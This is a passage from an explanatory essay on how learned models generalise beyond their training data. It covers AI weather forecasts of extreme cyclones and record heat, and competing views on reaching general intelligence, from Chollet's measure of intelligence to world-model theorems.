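The networks trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean predicted that every test storm in that ocean would strengthen. On 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the networks trained without that ocean's strong cyclones did about as well as those trained on all the data. The Western Pacific test is more demanding than the North Atlantic test because the Western Pacific accounted for about 51% of the strong-cyclone data and the North Atlantic for about 9%. The North Atlantic test also had only four storms.

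The network had learned something about strong cyclones that did not depend on the ocean. Sun and colleagues found this transfer surprising, because the inputs implicitly reveal where a storm is. The network could therefore have learned separate rules for each ocean, as a network trained on SCAN may learn separate phrases for each verb. The abstraction it learned was limited, because it still required examples of strong cyclones somewhere.

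The training data for the networks that failed still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these examples did not help the networks with tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, and have their strongest winds close to the centre.

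How the researchers selected the data may have made the failure worse. They removed every moment below 988 hPa and the two time steps before it. The remaining data therefore included storms that stopped strengthening near 988 hPa, but none that continued. A network that predicted levelling off at that point had learned a real pattern in its data, much like the pattern in SCAN's training set, where "jump" always appears alone. Any historical record has a similar gap beyond its strongest storm, but that gap affects very few storms, while this one affected a quarter of the data.

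### Why the average scores did not change

The usual measures did not reveal the problem. The networks trained without strong cyclones forecast global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones about as well as the others. They even predicted the paths of the strongest storms equally well, because a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

Cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the grid points in climate simulations, according to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026). If the squared error at those points started at the same level as everywhere else and then doubled, the global average would rise by only 0.5%. The paper compares two newer models, GenCast and FourCastNet 3, and finds that GenCast's advantage was about 1% globally but 3% to 5% around cyclones for most of the first nine days. Even the local score was incomplete,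 because GenCast underestimated peak winds more than FourCastNet 3 did for about the first six days.

Good average accuracy can also hide rare failures in predicting a storm's path. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, another learned model, predicted cyclone paths better than physical models overall but did worse than they did on the few storms that turned suddenly.

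### Strong storms without the right balance of forces

Learning the physics would mean learning relations between winds, pressure and heat that hold at every strength. Sun and colleagues checked one such relation. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds circling a cyclone approximately satisfy

g × slope = V² ÷ r + f × V

Here V is the wind speed at distance r from the centre, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and f depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. The slope is how steeply a surface of equal pressure rises away from the centre. The left side is the pull towards low pressure, and the right side is the two effects that push the circling air outwards.

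The cyclones in ERA5 satisfied this balance, but the forecasts violated it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not the training data included strong cyclones. The networks trained on the full data could therefore forecast a strong storm fairly well while violating a basic rule about its structure, much as a transformer could predict orbits without using Newton's law. They succeeded because their training data included similar storms. Sun and colleagues add that requiring a network's forecasts to satisfy the balance might not improve its forecasts of stronger storms.

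Other evidence suggests that learned models capture some physics. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models correctly predicted how the atmosphere responds to small local disturbances unlike anything in training. Chalumeau and colleagues found that newer models also preserve the tendency for stronger winds to accompany lower pressure. In cyclones from 2025, the rank correlation between the two was −0.83 for FGN, a model from Google DeepMind, and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the European Centre's weather analyses. FGN's training scored each variable separately at each location, so it didn't directly reward this relation. But a model can reproduce a correlation across storms without correctly balancing the forces within each storm, and both models still made the peak winds too weak.

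### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, used real record-breaking weather rather than artificially making weather unprecedented by deleting training data. For each grid cell and calendar month, they found the extremes in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, then looked for weather over land that went beyond them. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Many of these came from the same events at neighbouring points.

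One study compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models forecast wind better. For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate at nearly every lead time, especially in the first few days.

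The learned models' forecasts were mostly too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records, and the models predicted too few records of each kind. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. For records broken by up to 6 degrees or 6 metres per second, charts that Zhang and colleagues presented in May 2026 show average errors in two-day forecasts of at most about 5 degrees for heat, 10 degrees for cold and 12 metres per second for wind. HRES's error hardly grew for cold records and grew only mildly for heat and wind. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation and behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap.

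But a local record may still be within the training distribution. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and the cyclone experiment suggests that a network can use what it has learned from other regions. Zhang and colleagues themselves mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because similar storms had occurred in other regions.

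### Why an average forecast rarely breaks a record

Two papers from October 2026 offer a statistical explanation for much of this result. Models like GraphCast issue a single forecast, and training them to minimise squared error pushes that forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the temperature on many similar days is equally likely to reach 36, 38 or 40 degrees. The best forecast by this measure is always 38. If researchers select only the days that reached 40, every forecast will be 2 degrees too low, and the shortfall will grow if they select even more extreme days. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather instead of an average, so it sometimes predicts 40.

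Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They also counted false alarms and separately examined cases where both GraphCast and HRES predicted a record, and HRES still did better. But Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, repeated the comparison on a coarser grid and found that the ranking for heat and cold depended on which reconstruction of the weather they treated as the truth. In two-day forecasts of these records, all three learned models beat HRES when judged against ERA5, but HRES beat them when judged against the European Centre's own analyses. HRES predicted the strength of observed wind records better in both cases, so the evidence of a weakness in the learned models is stronger for wind than for temperature.

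Both papers recommend testing ensembles, which are sets of forecasts of a range of possible outcomes. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with the European Centre's physical one on records set in 2022. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18% to 34% better for heat and 34% to 41% better for cold on a measure covering only the range beyond the old record. For wind, three of them scored 16% to 19% better, and the fourth, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse. For the most extreme heat, the gains came mainly from fewer false alarms, since the physical ensemble predicted such heat eight times as often as it occurred. For the most extreme cold, all four learned ensembles also did better on the events that happened.

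Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found that 39% to 45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble. For two learned ensembles, it was 9% to 21%. A simple statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's misses to between 9% and 16%, which means many of the misses came from errors that forecasters already know how to adjust for. The corrected ensemble still scored worse than the learned ones when false alarms also counted.

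These results are good evidence that local records don't generally limit what the models can forecast. They don't overturn the cyclone experiment, because nobody removed similar events from these models' training data. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and they suggest more experiments that retrain models without extremes. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to fail in the same way because they learn in the same way, but they tested only FourCastNet, which produces single forecasts. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) still calls it an open question whether data-driven models can exceed the extremes in their training data.

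### Simulated storms and hybrid models

One possible remedy is to add simulated extremes to the training data. Physical models can produce many storms that are possible but have never occurred. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines a physical climate model with a fast learned one to find such events with less computation. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona until a weather model turned it towards the east coast of the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The altered storm's pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's.

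Zhang and colleagues describe training on simulated extremes as promising, but they cite only evidence that FourCastNet forecasts cyclones better when its training data include strong ones from the historical record. Even if simulated storms work as well, they would add stronger storms to the training data rather than teach the network to extrapolate, much as KataGo's developers added rings to its training games. That may be enough for a forecaster, provided the simulations include storms as strong as those to come.

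Hybrid models keep some of the physical equations. NeuralGCM, for example, calculates the large-scale movement of air with equations and uses a network for processes too small for its grid. The equations hold for storms of any strength, but the network must still cope with unfamiliar conditions. This could matter a great deal for tropical cyclones, since the rising moist air that drives them is one of the processes a hybrid may leave to its network. Sun and colleagues say that researchers should test hybrids thoroughly before assuming they solve the problem. Dumé reported in June 2026, in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*, that Zhang and his colleague Sebastian Engelke were working on improved models that might be hybrids.

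Weaker physical guidance has helped with a related problem. According to *WIND* (2026), learned models that start from a warmer climate drift back towards the climate of their training data, much as the networks trained without strong cyclones weakened a storm that was already strong. The researchers prevented this drift by holding the global average temperature at a warmer level during the forecast and letting the model produce the local weather, but they had to supply the amount of warming.

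## What researchers conclude about the route to general intelligence

Weather researchers can prepare a learned model for stronger storms by adding simulated storms to its training data or building physical equations into it. Researchers who hope to build generally intelligent systems face a similar choice, and they draw different lessons from failures like those described earlier. Some conclude that high scores were never a good measure of intelligence. Others want to build objects and rules into the design, train agents with rewards in much richer environments, or train on much broader data.

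### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that skill at a task reveals little about a system's intelligence, because developers can buy skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. A hand-written chess program may play well, but its programmer did the thinking. Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. Leaving out weights and averages, each task contributes

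generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

All three quantities depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the shortest adequate solution that is missing from the shortest solution to the training examples. Prior knowledge is the share that the system has before training, and experience is the relevant information it gains during training. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.1. If one needs experience of 0.2 and the other needs 0.5, the first scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and the second scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1.

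By this standard, the Atari agents' 200 million frames of practice count against them even on the games they play well. But nobody can calculate the exact scores, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general and nobody knows how to list everything a person or language model knew beforehand.

Chollet designed ARC as a practical substitute for measuring each solver's prior knowledge and experience. Its puzzles give only a few examples and draw on basic ideas, so both should be roughly equal for all solvers. This works less well for language models, because their earlier practice with similar puzzles is unknown. Their high scores are good evidence of skill at new puzzles of this kind, but can't be used to calculate how efficiently the models acquired that skill.

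The definition also gives little guidance on how to build such a system. A generally capable system would still score poorly if it had needed an enormous amount of experience to become capable.

### Building in objects and rules

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that networks need built-in operations on variables, so that a rule such as "copy x" applies to any x. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he describes networks that were trained to copy binary numbers using only even examples, which all end in 0. The networks failed on odd numbers, typically turning 1111 into 1110. A person would probably copy the number correctly. However, the examples fit the rule "copy every digit but the last, then write 0" equally well, so they were as misleading as SCAN's isolated "jump".

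*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) argues that people learn quickly because they start with some understanding of physical objects and other minds, and because they build new concepts from parts and causes. Someone who has learned the Atari game Frostbite can immediately try for the lowest score instead of the highest, whereas DQN would have to retrain. In Lake's later work on small invented languages, a standard transformer acquired some of the missing ability through practice, which complicates this argument.

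Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols and logical rules. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that explicit rules and reusable components help a system handle unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts. They cite systems that progressed from small to larger sorting problems, from short to longer sums, and from fewer to more disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They add that the benefit depends on whether the built-in knowledge still holds in the new setting.

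Even a correct rule does not prevent shortcuts, because the network may attach the wrong meaning to the symbols. For example, a network might have to identify the handwritten digits in three images, guided only by the rule that the first two digits add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by calling every image 0. In another example that Marra and colleagues discuss, a driving system learns to represent pedestrians as red lights, since a car must stop for both. The mistake is harmless until someone reuses the system in an emergency vehicle, which is allowed to drive through red lights and so might not stop for pedestrians.

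Logical inference can also require a great deal of computation. One common method converts the rules into a circuit that is quick to evaluate, but in the worst case the circuit grows exponentially with the length of the rules. Marra and colleagues reply that approximate methods often make the computation manageable, with some loss of accuracy or certainty.

### Nine objects, then sixteen

Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a milder kind of built-in structure in *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*. Their game has a 6 by 6 board with nine objects, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours, and a bucket at each corner. The player must move every object into a bucket according to a hidden rule, which might assign a bucket to each colour or require the player to remove the objects in reading order. The only feedback is whether the game accepts each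 move.

The researchers trained transformers by reinforcement learning, usually on one rule at a time, with two kinds of input. The object-based input describes each object by its colour, shape and position. The grid-based input has a separate map of the board for each colour and each shape, so the network has to work out that the red thing and the square thing on the same cell are one object.

They then tested the object-based networks on boards with 16 objects. Errors rose only modestly for rules that match colours or shapes to buckets, but often much more for rules about order, which require the network to compare objects. The modest rise for matching rules is weak evidence of abstraction, because the right bucket for a red square doesn't depend on how many other objects there are. If the extra objects used parts of the input that were always empty in training, some of the errors may also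 come from the unfamiliar format, as happened with addition.

The grid-based networks were trained with objects only on the white squares of a checkerboard pattern, then tested with at least one object elsewhere. Error rates typically rose from between 25% and 35% to between 55% and 75%. For rules that assign a bucket to each quarter of the board, they exceeded 80%, which is worse than the 75% expected from choosing one of the four buckets at random. These were the easiest rules for the grid-based networks to learn. The networks had probably learned what to do on particular squares, so learning a rule quickly did not mean they had learned it in a general form.

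Because the two kinds of network faced different changes, these tests can't show which input generalises better. A fairer comparison measured how much earlier training helped with a new rule. One rule combined reading order with moving each object to the nearest bucket. After learning the two parts separately, object-based networks mastered the combination in about a fifth of the moves they would have needed from scratch, while grid-based networks gained little. But some unsuitable earlier rules also hindered object-based networks more. Mathew and colleagues call all these findings exploratory because they made hundreds of comparisons with few training runs.

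People had decided in advance what the objects were, as they had for the Atari agents that received lists of objects. The performance of some of those agents dropped less when the game changed.

### Reward in a rich enough environment

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) take nearly the opposite view in *Reward is enough*. They propose that an agent which learns to maximise reward in a complex environment will develop perception, memory, language, social skills and general intelligence because these help it get more reward. A squirrel that maximises its food supply, for instance, must recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and anticipate what other squirrels will do. If so, designers would not have to build in each ability separately.

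In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating human data can't take systems far beyond what people already know, and that agents should learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and produced about 100 million more through its own attempts.

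Some of the best evidence that richer environments produce more general agents comes from DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). A program generated a vast range of tasks in simulated three-dimensional worlds, with varying layouts, goals and hidden rules for how objects change when they touch. The agent, AdA, had several attempts at each task and could remember the earlier ones. Training favoured tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it. On new tasks, AdA experimented and improved within a few attempts, about as quickly as people did, without any change to its weights. It adapted better when it had a larger network, a longer memory and more varied training tasks.

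AdA's test tasks came from the same family of worlds as its training tasks, just as CoinRun's new levels came from the same game as its training levels. The experiment shows that varied training can produce an agent that quickly learns new rules within a family of worlds, which the Atari agents could not do. It doesn't show how AdA would perform in a different kind of world, and people still had to design a family rich enough to teach the skill.

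A more basic objection to relying on reward is that no amount of training on CoinRun's original levels would have given the agent a reason to prefer the coin to the wall. Richens and Everitt (2024) argue similarly in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent rewarded across many environments has an incentive to learn cause and effect, but can't do so if its training data fit several causal explanations equally well. Supporters of *Reward is enough* can reply that a rich environment would separate coins from walls. That reply makes the hypothesis hard to test, because they can blame any failure on an environment that wasn't rich enough.

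### Breadth of data

Another response to the failures of narrow training is to train on a much broader range of data. In 2021, OpenAI introduced CLIP, which learned to match 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text. Without training on ImageNet's labelled examples, one version of CLIP classified 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, the same share as a conventional network trained on ImageNet. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, CLIP scored 60.2% and the conventional network 25.2%.

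CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, any of which might have made it more robust. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the possible causes one at a time: the size of the training set, its variety, the use of language in training and in testing, and the training objective. Variety explained most of the improvement, and the other factors contributed little or nothing.

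Sketches are common on the web, so they were probably not out-of-distribution for CLIP. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed drawings and other artistic images from a large web dataset before training CLIP models on it. These models did much worse on artistic images than models whose training data included them. Broad data therefore seems to help partly by making more inputs familiar. That may be all a user needs, but success on familiar kinds of images is weaker evidence that the network has a general concept of, say, a dog.

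Language models have the broadest training of all. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models rely on memorised solutions by rewriting famous puzzles so that the answers became trivial. One such puzzle might ask how a farmer can take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat with room for all of them. The models often did worse on the easy versions than on the originals, and many of their wrong answers seemed to come from the original solutions. The Atari agents failed in a similar way on simplified games.

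The models that made these mistakes were from 2025, and newer ones may no longer make them. The atomic chess results show that habits from standard chess can still interfere in 2026 models, even when the prompt describes the new rules. But atomic chess isn't a simpler form of chess, so those results don't show that the models would fail on easier versions of familiar tasks.

### What an agent's choices can reveal about its knowledge

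These disagreements are mostly about how to produce general ability. Two theorems from Google DeepMind instead concern what an agent must know if it already has that ability.

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that makes good decisions after a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model, which describes what influences what and how strongly. Knowing what usually occurs together isn't enough. A falling barometer often comes before rain, but if someone pushes the needle down by hand, an agent that knows what causes what will not expect rain.

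The proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 30%. The researchers tell it that someone will make it rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is p, the total chance is

q + (1 − q) × p

If the agent starts taking the umbrella when q passes 12.5%, then p must be 20%, because 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.3. The researchers can therefore infer p from the agent's choices, even though the agent never states it. By repeating this with many combinations of changes, they can work out the causal links as well as the probabilities.

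The theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every relevant part of the environment, including parts it can't observe, but the agent is told what has changed. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, just as taking an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. This second assumption excludes most games and robots, though Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended. If the agent's decisions are good but not perfect, its choices reveal only an approximate model, which may leave out weak causes.

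### Long goals and a lever that sometimes works

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent whose actions affect its environment and who must achieve many different goals, some requiring a long series of steps. They prove that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can use them to calculate the approximate probability of each result of each action.

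For example, suppose a lever opens a gate 70% of the time. The agent can choose between two goals for the next 100 pulls, to open the gate at most k times or to open it more than k times, and its first move commits it to one of them. A competent agent will choose the more likely goal, so its choice will switch when k is about 70. The error in a probability calculated from such choices is at most

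√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here P is the true probability and n is the largest number of steps in the agent's goals. The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the error for the lever is at most about 7 percentage points when n is 101 and 0.7 points when n is 10,001. Even if δ is 0.9, the error is at most about 2 points when n is 10,001. An agent can therefore be quite unreliable and still need accurate knowledge if its goals have enough steps. It may know much less about rare events, because the possible error can be large compared with a small probability.

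The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe every state and reach it from any other, and that the rules never change. The failure rate must also hold for every goal up to the given length, though the proof uses only a small set of these goals. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method still recovered the probabilities well from agents that failed completely on some goals, as long as they did well on average.

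Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model. They add that coping with a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same one. An agent with the right probabilities can plan just as well without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. It needs to know this only when someone interferes with one of them.

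### What the theorems leave open

The failures in the earlier cases are consistent with both theorems, because the systems that failed did not meet the theorems' conditions. A Pong agent that loses when its opponent stands still does not cope with a wide range of changes, so the theorems don't imply that it learned how the ball moves. They also don't establish how much an agent must know if it copes with only a few changes.

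Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot become general without learning a model of the world, and they see this as a reason to build agents with explicit models. But they also suggest that training on varied tasks could lead a network to learn an implicit model, which is closer to the view that general intelligence will come from reward and experience. The theorem is compatible with both approaches because it concerns what a successful agent has learned, not how it was designed or trained.

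Richens and colleagues show that an observer can calculate a world model from the agent's choices. This doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, and they warn against stronger claims about what the agent knows. The work on Othello-GPT, by contrast, examined the network's internal activity. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" surprisingly ambiguous and notes that even a policy for choosing actions can count as containing one implicitly.

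Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what their result implies for agents that can't observe everything that matters, which includes most real agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to these agents.

### How much an agent should forget

An accurate model of the world may contain far more detail than a task requires. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, ask how an agent can use what it learned on small problems to solve larger ones. Their agent treats different histories as equivalent if it places them in the same abstract state. They prove an upper limit on how much reward the agent can lose in the larger problem. It has two main parts:

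- the loss from treating situations as the same when they call for different actions
- the loss from differences between training and test, including abstract states that were rare or absent in training

Using more abstract states reduces the first loss but can increase the second.

The researchers illustrate this with the children's game of "hot and cold" on an endless grid. The agent moves up, down, left or right and is told only whether it has moved closer to the goal or farther away. It remembers a fixed number of recent moves and signals. The researchers calculated good actions for starting points within three steps of the goal, then tested the agent from 50 steps away.

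The agent made the fewest mistakes when it remembered about four steps. One or two steps gave too little information about the goal's direction. With longer memories, the agent often met sequences that had never occurred near the goal, so it had to choose at random. With four moves and two signals possible at each step, there are at most 8⁴ = 4,096 different records of four steps, but nearly 17 million of eight. Remembering more made the agent's information more specific to the places where it had trained, much as the grid-based networks in the Game of Hidden Rules had learned about particular squares.

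Mustakim and Lehnert suggest that robust generalisation may come from using fewer abstract states rather than larger models, and may even require fewer states. Their theorem doesn't prove that requirement, because an upper limit on the loss can't show that an agent with more states must do badly. A neural network might use one sequence to guess what to do in a similar one, but the agent in the example couldn't, because it looked up each sequence in a table. A large network can also learn a simple abstraction, and in CoinRun the larger network did better on new levels once it had enough training levels.

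In the researchers' theory, only the starting point changes, while the rules and rewards stay the same. They leave open how an agent could discover the right abstraction for itself. In the hot-and-cold game, they chose what the agent would remember and found the best memory length by testing on the larger problem.
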